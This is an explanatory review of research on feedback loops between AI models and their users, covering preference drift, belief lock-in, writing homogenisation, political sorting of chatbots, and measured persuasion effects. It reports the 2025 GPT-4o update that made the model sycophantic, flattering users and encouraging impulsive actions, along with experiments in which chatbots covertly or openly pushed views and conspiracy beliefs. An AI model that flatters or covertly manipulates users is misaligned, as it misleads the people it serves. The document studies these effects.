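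The experiments are a weaker test of drifting preferences. The main runs used ρ = 0.01, so after 20 rounds at least 82% of the users' preferences still came from their initial preferences. The two runs with 90% reference data resembled each other mainly because so little of their data came from users' picks. With ρ = 0.3, airplanes took over more slowly. The early output was only about 10% airplanes, which weakened the users' preference for them until airplanes became common enough to restore it.

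The pattern held in other models. After ten rounds, about 59% of the images from a second type of image generator were airplanes, and three separate runs gave nearly identical results. GPT-2 was trained on news articles with simulated readers who preferred sports, and after ten rounds over 90% of what it wrote was about sports. These experiments simulated all of the users' choices, so they show what the assumed rules lead to, not how fast real people's tastes change.

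### What reference data costs

Some kinds of reference data cost more than others. Wei and colleagues therefore look for the cheapest mixture that keeps chosen classes above a minimum share of the output. In their main test, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to stay above 8%. A picture from any of these classes cost 25 to 30 units, compared with 1 unit for an airplane or a car.

Their method plans for the worst case, in which users never pick a protected class. The reference data must then supply the whole 8% by itself. With 5,000 training pictures per round, that means buying 400 pictures of each protected class every round, at a total cost of about 44,000. These 1,600 pictures fill almost all of the reference data, which is 33% of the training set. The results after 20 rounds were:

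| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Lowest share of a protected class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten classes equally | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| All ten classes equally | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed mixture | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed mixture met the target for a third less than the equal mixture that also met it. The worst-case reasoning is more robust than the convergence theorem, because a model that reproduces its training data will keep each protected class above the minimum in every round, even if the loop never converges.

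But the design protects only what the developer thought to list. The design included no reference pictures of birds, cats, deer or dogs, so those could still disappear. It also relies on the model reproducing its training mixture, which GPT-2 did poorly. Wei and colleagues wanted world news to make up at least 15% of its output. They raised the target in their calculation to 40% to compensate for the model's errors, and still got only 14%.

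### When better picks make a model worse

A model may also learn from other models' output. Zhang and colleagues study two models that train on real data, each other's output and users' picks. They prove that both models stabilize if each uses enough real data. Adding more picks brings a single model closer to what its users want when those picks directly reflect the goal, but with two models it can move a model further from what its users want.

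One cause is conflicting tastes among users. Zhang and colleagues trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one for users who liked warm colors and one for users who liked cool colors, then raised the share of picks in the warm model's training data from 50% to 60%. This helped the warm model when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but made it worse by its own users' standard when the cool model supplied more. When the two models depended heavily on each other, neither produced much that its users liked, and extra picks made little difference.

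Curation can also backfire when users make good picks. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a model that writes captions and a model that draws pictures from them, each learning from the other. In a version with simpler numbers, users' picks make captions 1 point more accurate but 1 point less detailed. The less detailed captions lead to plainer pictures, and half of the lost detail carries over to the next captions, so the loss builds up to 2 points. If each lost point of detail also lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, accuracy ends up 0.6 points below where it started (1 − 1.6 = −0.6). The original example has the same reversal at its equilibrium, but with its numbers, repeated retraining would move the models away from that equilibrium.

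A developer who checked only whether the picked captions were more accurate than the rejected ones would miss this narrowing. To detect it, the developer would have to examine the models' output after several rounds of retraining.

### Is there still independent data?

All of these remedies assume a source of data outside the loop. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, object that this source may no longer exist. A developer can keep a dataset clean by keeping old text, filtering out machine-written text, and paying people to write new text, but these steps can't make people's behavior independent of the models that have already influenced them.

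In the example with sunsets and portraits, suppose half the training data is pictures that people make themselves. If the model has no effect on those pictures, sunsets settle at 55%, as before. If people's own pictures move halfway from the original mix toward the model's mix, sunsets settle at 60%, and if they move nine-tenths of the way, sunsets settle at 81%. If people copy the model's mix completely, the share of sunsets approaches 100%. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much the model influences people. Pictures from partly influenced people still limit the narrowing, but a developer would need more of them to get the same effect.

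The objection is weaker against archives. Text from before chatbots is independent of them, and a developer can reuse it in every round. But it can't show what uninfluenced people would think or write today. A model tied closely to an archive would resist real changes in language and opinion along with the changes it caused. New data is current, but nobody knows how much of it reflects earlier models. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that there isn't enough evidence to say how widely people now hand decisions over to AI. They also note that nobody has studied the full loop, in which people's more uniform output becomes training data for the models that made it uniform.

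Even when the reference data is perfectly independent, the AI system's output still shapes users' preferences. In Wei and colleagues' model, those preferences stop changing only when they match the average features of the output. When the equilibrium is unique, it does not depend on what users originally wanted. The choice of reference data then helps determine both what the system produces and what users end up liking. This follows from the assumption that users have no lasting tastes of their own, which is surely too strong.

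## Can the loop hold a population's opinions in place or drive them apart?

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that users and a chatbot that learn from each other may become too confident for new evidence to change their beliefs, which they call lock-in. This happens if neither allows for the other's influence, because they then count the same evidence repeatedly. Lock-in could affect even opinions about facts, which should otherwise resist a chatbot's influence better than tastes do, because people keep meeting evidence that doesn't come from the chatbot. Other mathematical models of the loop predict milder convergence, or groups that move apart. The predictions differ because the models make a few different assumptions about how people respond to AI systems and to each other.

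### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 100 users want to know how many minutes of homework a ten-year-old can do before it stops helping. In each round, every user makes one noisy measurement, perhaps by watching a child. Statisticians describe each user's belief by an estimate and a precision, which expresses confidence in the estimate. If one measurement has a precision of 1, a belief based on 20 measurements has a precision of 20. The correct way to combine two independent beliefs is to add their precisions and average their estimates, weighted by precision.

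Each user combines their own measurements with the chatbot's belief, and the chatbot combines the beliefs of all the users. Both sides treat the other's belief as independent evidence, even though the chatbot's answer already reflects the user's earlier measurements. As a result, the user counts those measurements twice. The chatbot then learns from this inflated belief and passes it on to everyone.

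Either side can discount what it hears. Let u be the users' trust in the chatbot and a the chatbot's trust in each user, where a trust of 0.5 means treating the other's belief as half as precise as it appears. Let U(t) be the precision of a user's belief after t rounds, and C(t) the precision of the chatbot's. With n users and a chatbot that makes no measurements of its own,

U(t + 1) = t + 1 + u·C(t)

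C(t + 1) = n·a·U(t)

The t + 1 in the first line is the number of measurements the user has made. Putting the two lines together gives

U(t + 2) = t + 2 + (n·a·u)·U(t)

Every two rounds, the old confidence grows by a factor of n·a·u, while the user's own evidence grows by only two measurements. If the factor is above 1, confidence grows exponentially, new measurements make up a vanishing share of the belief, and the estimate freezes. If it is below 1, the user's own evidence keeps a steady share and everyone converges on the truth. The condition for lock-in is therefore

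(number of users) × (chatbot's trust in users) × (users' trust in chatbot) > 1

With 100 users, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to raise the product of the number of users and the two trust values above 1. If both trust values are 0.2, the product is 4. After 20 rounds, each user has made 20 measurements and the whole group has made 2,000, but each user is as confident as someone who has made about 930,000. If both values are 0.05, the product is 0.25 and each user's precision after 20 rounds is about 26, of which 20 comes from their own measurements. In Qiu and colleagues' numerical runs, beliefs approached the truth when the product was 0.9 or 1, although users were overconfident at 1. At 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a wrong value.

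"Wrong" here means anything other than exactly right. In the example where trust is 0.2, the frozen estimate is mostly an average of what 100 people measured in the first few rounds, so its typical error is only about 6% of the typical error of a single measurement. Lock-in would do more damage if the early evidence misled everyone in the same direction, or if the truth changed later and nobody noticed. The proof covers neither case, because it assumes independent errors and a fixed truth.

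The threshold also depends on how the chatbot combines its users' beliefs. The number of users matters because the chatbot treats them as 100 separate sources. If it instead treated their average as one person's belief, its trust in each would be 1/100, the product would equal u, and lock-in would require users to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people do discount large groups, since a poll of 5 million may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. They also expect fact-checking, and abilities that AI systems gain without human data, to work against lock-in. But low trust also makes users miss most of what the others know. At a trust of 0.05, they end up with a precision of 26 when the group has made 2,000 measurements.

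### A hundred agents and four arguments

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with beliefs written in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum: whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether Citizens United was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court. In each round, the authority read the group's beliefs and stated its own, and the simulated people updated theirs according to an assigned level of trust. Another language model scored each belief on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

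Over 200 rounds, the agents' opinions became less varied on all four topics and ended near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, their opinions started in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended tightly clustered around 0.9. Eight runs with different topics and starting beliefs gave similar results.

This is weak evidence about chatbots and people. The simulation didn't retrain the authority's weights, but only put the current beliefs in its prompt. The agents ran on the same language model as the authority, which may have made them unusually likely to accept its answers. The instructions also encouraged agreement. The authority had to choose one of the existing beliefs, and the agents were told that the authority was an expert and that they must take an "unambiguous stance" in fewer than ten words. Such instructions discourage mixed views and may explain part of the move to the extremes. No new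 evidence entered the discussion, so the simulation shows a loss of variety but doesn't test whether the final beliefs would resist evidence. Qiu and colleagues list that test as future work, and looked separately for a loss of variety in real chat logs.

### Fixed, updated and personalized models

With writing style, there is no truth to converge on, so the question is only how much variety survives. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe each author by how often they use various features of language. Author i has a current style pᵢ and a preferred style rᵢ that never changes, and writes with the help of a model whose style is qᵢ. In each round,

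new pᵢ = (1 − h)·pᵢ + h·[(1 − c)·rᵢ + c·qᵢ]

Here h is how quickly the author adapts, and c is conformity, the strength of the model's pull relative to the author's own preference. Thejaswi and colleagues compare three arrangements:

- **A fixed shared model.** Everyone uses the same q, which never changes.
- **An updated shared model.** Everyone uses the same q, and the developer retrains it on what they write: new q = k·q + (1 − k) × (average of all authors' new styles).
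- **Personalized models.** Each author's model learns partly from that author: new qᵢ = k·qᵢ + (1 − k)·[s × (author i's new style) + (1 − s) × (average of all authors' new styles)].

Here k is how much of its old style a model keeps, and s is how personal the training is. Neither h nor k affects the equilibrium. If all authors have the same conformity c, either shared model shrinks the difference between any two of them to 1 − c times what they would prefer. Personalized models shrink it less, to (1 − c)/(1 − sc) times what they would prefer.

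For example, suppose Ana likes to use contractions 80% of the time and Ben 20%. Conformity is 0.8, and the fixed model uses contractions 10% of the time. They end up as follows:

| Arrangement | Ana | Ben | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Fixed shared model | 24% | 12% | 12 points |
| Updated shared model | 56% | 44% | 12 points |
| Personalized, s = 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
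| Personalized, s = 1 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Ana and Ben become alike because they both conform to the same model, and they would become just as alike if that model had never learned from anyone. Retraining it only moves the norm from the developer's 10% to their own average of 50%.

If conformity varies, the least conforming authors have the most influence on an updated model. If Ana's conformity is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.9, the model settles at 70%, much closer to Ana's preference than to Ben's. In simulations with 100 authors whose conformity varied, the updated shared model did lead to less variety than the fixed one. Raising s from 0 to 1 tripled the variety among users of personalized models, from 0.057 to 0.171 on a scale where 0 means everyone writes alike. Thejaswi and colleagues chose the settings for illustration, so these figures aren't forecasts.

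They also ask why writers would conform. Matching the norm makes a text easier to read, but the writer loses some of their voice and stands out less. A writer who stands out also makes everyone else more distinctive by contrast, but has no reason to consider that benefit when deciding how much to conform. If the weights are 3 for readability, 1 for keeping one's voice and 1 for standing out, each writer chooses a conformity of ⅔. All of them would be better off at ½, where a standard measure of variety would be 2.25 times as high. This result assumes a fixed model and writers whose quirks don't overlap. If nobody cares about standing out, the problem disappears and conformity is just useful standardization.

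### When users sort themselves by politics

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how users' choice between competing chatbots could make the chatbots diverge, even if no user changes their mind. Left-leaning and right-leaning users pick different chatbots, and each developer trains on feedback from its own users. The chatbots then grow more different, which sorts the users further.

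Some evidence supports the first two steps. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. To test the effect of feedback, Törnberg and colleagues took a model from each of three families and trained two copies of it on simulated ratings. One copy's audience was 90% Democrats and the other's was 90% Republicans. They then asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The copies disagreed on 41% of the questions in one model family, 21% in another and 12% in the third.

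Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, because the researchers did not train any pairs on identical audiences for comparison. But the average difference was in the expected political direction in all 15 runs. The 90–10 split was deliberately extreme, and gentler training reduced the disagreement to between 3% and 4% in the two families tested.

Törnberg and colleagues then combined these steps in a simulation with 5,000 users and four models. A simpler version shows when the spiral starts. Half the users have a political position of −1 and half +1, and two models start close to the centre, at −x and +x. Each user picks the closer model with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2αx)), where α is how sharply users respond to political differences. When x is small, the models' audiences have average positions of about −αx and +αx. Suppose the developers then retrain each model to a weighted average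 of its audience's position (weight w) and a neutral baseline of zero (weight 1 − w). The models land at about −wαx and +wαx, so they move apart if wα is above 1 and back together if it is below 1.

With w = 0.8 and α = 2, models that start 0.05 on either side of the centre move out to 0.08, 0.13 and 0.20, and eventually settle at 0.71. With α = 1, they return to the centre. The experiment with real users can't distinguish these cases, because the partisan gap of 10.3 percentage points in its first task implies an α of about 1 or about 2, depending on how different the chatbots seemed to users. The full simulation also gave plausible scenarios on both sides of its threshold. Nobody has tested whether users would notice the differences that such training creates and choose accordingly.

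Pooling feedback from both audiences stops the spiral. In a test with one small model, it cut disagreement between the copies from 31.9% to 3.8%. But if developers all train on the same pool, they are in effect running one updated shared model, and Thejaswi and colleagues' results suggest that users will then grow more alike. Törnberg and colleagues add that somebody must decide whose preferences the pool should represent.

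Personalization might let one model serve both Democrats and Republicans. When Törnberg and colleagues trained single models on ratings labelled by party, one model family answered the two groups differently on about a fifth of the questions, and another on only 3–4%. Users of the first family might share a chatbot and still receive politically different information, which would be harder for outsiders to see.

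### Opinion networks with a fixed AI system

People also influence each other, which the models so far leave out. In the classic model of opinion networks, published by Morris DeGroot in 1974, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with an average of their neighbours' opinions, and they usually reach a consensus. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a lasting pull toward each person's original opinion, which allows disagreement to persist:

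new opinion = z × (original opinion) + (1 − z) × (average of neighbours' opinions)

The number z is the person's stubbornness. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) add an AI system that edits people's posts, so neighbours see the edited opinion instead of the original. In their simplest version, each edit moves an opinion a fixed fraction e of the way toward the system's neutral point.

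Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1, the original average is 0.4, the system's neutral point is 0.8 and e is 0.1. Editing everyone's posts once raises the average expressed opinion by 0.04. But readers absorb some of that shift and write their next posts from their new opinions, and the system edits those too. If stubbornness is 0.2, the average opinion x settles where x = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.08), which gives 0.514. The average has then risen by 0.114, nearly three times the effect of a single edit, and has crossed the midpoint of the scale.

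If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the general multiplier is (1 − z)/(z + (1 − z)e), which can also be less than 1. With a stubbornness of 0.6, the population moves by only 0.025.

Real language models show a bias like the one in this example. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to rewrite people's posts and arguments on contested topics without changing the meaning. All nine shifted opinions in consistent directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. The researchers then used one model's measured shifts to simulate opinion change on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using the AI system. On abortion, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit. The simulation used real links between users but artificial values for their opinions and stubbornness, and it assumed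 that users accepted every edit.

A platform can also influence the direction of the bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced a feature of X in which Grok explains posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The bias was no longer statistically significant when they removed the guideline in X's published prompt that asks for insights that challenge "mainstream narratives".

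### When the AI system learns from the network

Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, extend the Friedkin-Johnsen model to a platform that retrains on people's opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite this as the main contrast with their own fixed system. Each round has four steps:

1. The platform predicts each person's opinion and shows them content to match.
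2. Each person starts the round with the opinion (1 − g) × (original opinion) + g × (prediction), where g is how susceptible they are to the platform.
3. People discuss the issue as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, but with this starting opinion in place of the original one.
4. The platform observes the resulting opinions and uses them as its next predictions.

Suppose two friends have original opinions of 20 and 80 on a 100-point scale, and each has a stubbornness of 0.5. Talking until their opinions stop changing cuts the gap between their starting opinions to a third, so without a platform they settle at 40 and 60. With a platform and a g of 0.5, the predictions are stable once the friends reach 44 and 56. If g is 0.9, the stable gap is about 3 points. If g is 1, every round cuts the remaining gap to a third until they agree completely.

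The platform in this example doesn't favor any opinion, and its predictions are exactly right once it reaches the stable point. It brings the friends' opinions closer together because it makes the result of one discussion the starting point for the next, so their original opinions count for less. Wu and colleagues prove that if everyone has the same number of friends and is equally susceptible and equally stubborn, raising g always reduces the variety of opinions and leaves the average unchanged. As g approaches 1, people on any connected network reach a consensus if each of them is partly but not completely stubborn.

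The platform can also link the opinions of people who never talk. Suppose it can't observe someone's opinion, so it predicts the average opinion of the people it does observe. If that average is 50, an unobserved person with an original opinion of 90 and a g of 0.5 will move to 70, even if they ignore all their friends. Wu and colleagues show that even such people join the consensus if everyone's g is 1.

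A personalized system preserves variety only if nothing else is drawing people together. Fully personalized writing models preserve all of it because the writers don't talk to each other. Wu and colleagues' platform also makes a separate prediction for each person it observes, but variety falls because the friends do talk. If the two friends ignored each other, the platform would return each one's own opinion, and the gap would stay at 60.

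### Which assumptions decide the outcome?

Early opinions become entrenched if nothing outside the loop keeps its weight as the rounds go by. Authors in Thejaswi and colleagues' model always give some weight to their preferred style, so an updated model ends in the same place wherever it starts. Above Qiu and colleagues' threshold, the weight on a user's own evidence shrinks to nothing, as does the weight on original opinions when g is 1. In both cases, people's opinions in the first few rounds determine their final opinions. Strong influence alone doesn't entrench early opinions. With a g of 0.9, the two friends nearly agree, but if one of them changed their original opinion for an outside reason, the shared opinion would move too.

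Opinions converge in these models partly because Qiu, Thejaswi, Wu and their colleagues all assume that people move toward what they read or hear, never away from it. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, users reacted against opposing content, and a single recommender could polarize them. If many real people react this way, developers could drive a population apart even without competing chatbots or political sorting.

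Without such a backlash, chatbots diverge only if they learn from separate streams of feedback and their users sort sharply enough. They can diverge even as the users of each one converge. Suppose people with opinions of 20 and 40 talk only to each other and use one platform, while people with opinions of 60 and 80 do the same on another. If g is 1, the groups settle at 30 and 70. Disagreement within each group disappears, but the groups' averages stay 40 points apart. A survey that tracked only the overall average would show no change. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026), a summary of Wu and colleagues' work by two of the researchers, does not settle what happens when the same people use several competing platforms.

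## What has been measured in real use?

The models described so far don't specify how strongly an AI system affects people or how strongly those people affect the next system. Researchers have run many experiments on the first effect, usually with short encounters. Evidence on the second comes largely from developers' own accounts. Qiu and colleagues looked for the complete loop in a year of chat logs, with mixed results.

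### Do people write more alike?

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) scored the complexity of nearly 780,000 texts: Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. It then measured how much the scores varied from text to text in each month from 2018 on. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance fell in all three collections. Among the abstracts, it had already been falling, and the decline became nearly three times as steep. Among the Reddit stories, it had shown no clear trend before the release. In local news, most of the drop came right at the release, when few reporters could have adopted ChatGPT, so that drop is hard to attribute to the tool.

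Sourati and colleagues also used a detector to estimate the share of each month's texts that were AI-written, and tested whether it predicted later changes in variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for local news. The Reddit result is fragile because the test fitted about 40 coefficients to 63 monthly observations. Even a solid result would not show whether people's own writing had changed, since variance can fall when some people paste in similar AI-written texts and everyone else writes as before.

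To isolate the effect of the chatbot, Sourati and colleagues had three language models polish texts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. Across datasets and models, polishing reduced the variance in the texts' complexity by 21–50%. This is good evidence that chatbot editing makes texts more alike, although the models are now old.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot they could use however they liked. About half of the 55 took little or no text from it. The others let it write much of the essay, and the share of neutral essays among them was 69% higher than among people who had no chatbot. But this comparison isn't randomized, because the heavy users chose how much to use the chatbot. People without a strong opinion about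 money may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result as people who wrote alone. If the same holds for ordinary users, a developer who trains on satisfaction ratings will not be able to tell from them that users' writing has become less creative and less their own.

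In a more controlled comparison, Abdulhai and colleagues gave three language models 86 essay drafts about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, along with an expert's comments that the students had used to revise them. The students' changes were small and moved their essays in different directions, while the models' changes were large and moved nearly all the essays in the same direction, into a part of the researchers' map of meanings that contained no student essays. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models removed 31–56% of the pronouns.

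Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. A model instructed to correct only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready. Sourati and colleagues found that polishing preserved meaning well, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95 out of 1. Both findings can be true because such scores compare the overall content of two texts, and swapping two words can reverse a claim while barely changing the score.

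Abdulhai and colleagues also studied peer reviews from a 2026 machine-learning conference. A detector had classified 21% of them as AI-generated, although the conference forbids such reviews. Among about 9,000 papers with one AI-generated and one human review, the AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. This 0.3-point gap is much smaller than the "full point" in the paper's abstract. The AI-generated reviews were also more than twice as likely to comment on reproducibility and less likely to comment on clarity. Comparing reviews of the same papers rules out differences between papers as the cause, but reviewers who use AI may have different standards even without it. Because the reviews are public, a later model could learn from them and mistake the AI's priorities for those of human reviewers.

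### Do people change their minds?

A chatbot can change people's opinions a lot in a single conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes. The AI systems raised agreement with their side by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political. Elite competitive debaters, who could win cash prizes, raised it by about 8 points.

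The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

The strength of a feedback loop depends partly on how much of the effect remains when the developer next collects data. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months later. The AI systems' effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another of their experiments, an AI system raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a possible £1, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. About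 four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but people who use a chatbot every day may have many such conversations between training runs.

People's opinions can also change without much change in what they post. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Chatbots told to argue for the theory substantially raised belief in it, and those told to argue against it substantially lowered belief. Participants then wrote mock social media posts. The chatbots that argued against the theory greatly improved the posts, while those that argued for it had little effect on them. If the same is true of real posts, less of the false belief would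 reach later training data than a survey of opinions would suggest.

Later corrections also reversed the increase in belief. This is some evidence against lock-in, but the participants started out unsure and had only just changed their minds. Instructing the chatbots to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies.

In all these experiments, participants had agreed to discuss a chosen topic. The same is true of the election studies that Waldron (2026) summarizes in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, in which chatbots in many cases moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 percentage points or more. Ordinary users mostly ask about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens then. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight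 weeks:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The last used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer attitude scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, so the open conversation's effect was about eleven times as large.

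This is the best evidence so far that experiments with assigned conversations overstate the political influence of chatbots in daily use. The covert effect depends on how persuasive the chatbot was and how often the policy came up, so it would presumably be larger for topics that users raise every day. All three groups used a chatbot throughout, so the experiment can't show how ordinary chatbot use changes opinions compared with no use. That comparison matters most for a feedback loop in which nobody intends to persuade anyone.

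The same limitation applies to arguments based on the absence of visible campaigns. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies haven't appeared outside them, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, suggests that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than it looks. Both points count against fears of manipulated elections, but they are less relevant to feedback loops, which could operate through advice that users asked for.

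Such advice can change people's behavior without changing their beliefs much. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly offered some of them a conversation of up to five minutes with an AI assistant about inflation. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how people's expectations of inflation translated into planned and actual spending, but their uncertainty, explanations of inflation and understanding of economics stayed largely the same. A model later trained on their spending would pick up the assistant's influence, which a survey of their beliefs about inflation would mostly miss.

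### Do rankings change what people click?

The most direct measurements of performative power, the largest change a firm could cause in people's data, come from web search. A search engine can change what people click just by reordering its results, and it can learn from those clicks. Hardt and colleagues used an earlier study of search ads to estimate that an ad in the second position gets about 0.023 clicks each time it appears, and that moving it to the top adds 0.0048, an increase of 21%. This is a lower bound on the search engine's power, because it could do more than reorder two ads.

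Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An Engine Not a Camera: Measuring Performative Power of Online Search*, then built a browser extension to measure performative power without the search company's cooperation. The extension randomly rearranges a participant's search results in the background, imitating an update to the search algorithm. The researchers compared tens of thousands of clicks under different arrangements. Because the arrangements are random, differences in clicks must come from the arrangement, not from some results being more relevant. The project page *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the European Commission's antitrust case about Google's comparison shopping service as the case study.

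However, a click on the top result doesn't show that the person's interests have changed. They may have wanted the same thing as before and clicked whatever was easiest to reach. Retraining on such clicks would still favor whatever already ranked highly, as with the promoted videos earlier, but unlike a change in opinion, the effect could disappear as soon as the ranking changed.

*New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018) describes an experiment in which eighty people used a Firefox extension for two months. The researchers switched each person between different versions of the new tab page. Recommendations on the page strongly reduced exploratory browsing. The study was small, but it compared each person's browsing at different times.

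Evidence that recommendations change political views is much less consistent. Qiu and colleagues cite randomized trials in which recommender systems created echo chambers, other studies that found the opposite, and systematic reviews that reached no definite conclusion. In one large experiment around the 2020 US election, Meta and academic researchers replaced some users' algorithmic Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones for three months. This changed what users saw and how much time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

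### What reaches the next model?

Developers train on what users write and how they rate answers. OpenAI's policy has been to train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, and to exclude business customers' data by default. Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products for permission to train on their chats in August 2025. We can tell from these policies that the data can get back to the developer, but not how much of it a given model learns from or how much a change in users' opinions would change the model's answers.

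The best-documented case of user feedback changing a chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. Standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released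 the update anyway.

The episode shows that a developer can add users' ratings to training and end up with a model that behaves noticeably differently. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is plausible, but it doesn't come from a published experiment that removed only the ratings. The episode also shows only the half of the loop in which users affect the model. Users' existing taste for agreement is enough to explain what happened, and nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that earlier versions had given them that taste.

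People noticed this change because it was large and sudden. A similar change spread over many updates would be harder to spot, particularly if users' standards shifted too. The early tests are also worrying because they relied partly on users' approval, which the update had trained the model to win.

### A year of chat logs

Qiu and colleagues looked for the whole loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a separate website over about a year. If users and models reinforce each other's ideas, the users' messages should become less varied, and the decline in variety should speed up when a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces an old one.

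Qiu and colleagues used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "meditation", and sorted about 5.4 million of them into a tree of nested clusters. Two concepts are closely related if a small cluster contains both. The main diversity measure compares random pairs of concepts from users' messages. It is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

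A single popular topic can strongly affect this measure. For each pair of concepts, the formula divides the size of the whole tree by the size of the smallest cluster that contains both, then averages the results. In a tree of a million concepts, an identical pair counts as a million and an unrelated pair as 1. Suppose one concept makes up 3.2% of all mentions and everything else is unrelated. About one pair in a thousand is then identical, which raises the average to about 1,000 and halves the diversity score, from 1 to 0.5. A news event or a popular prompt could cause this drop even if people's views had not narrowed.

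Across all concepts, diversity fell over time in conversations with both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Among moral, political and religious concepts, it fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

To test the effect of new versions, Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design. They fitted one curve to diversity before the website switched versions and another afterwards, and checked whether the slope changed on the day of the switch. If diversity starts falling faster on exactly that day, the new version is a likely cause, because most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, the slope turned downward at all three switches for which they had data. When they repeated the test with five other measures or selections of data, the results for two of the switches were largely consistent. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, only two of the six results were statistically significant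 declines, and one was in the opposite direction.

Changes in who was using the site could have produced these bends, so Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users. They tested whether each person's messages became less varied after more version changes, controlling for time, language and other factors. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant. The estimate for the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), and another was practically zero.

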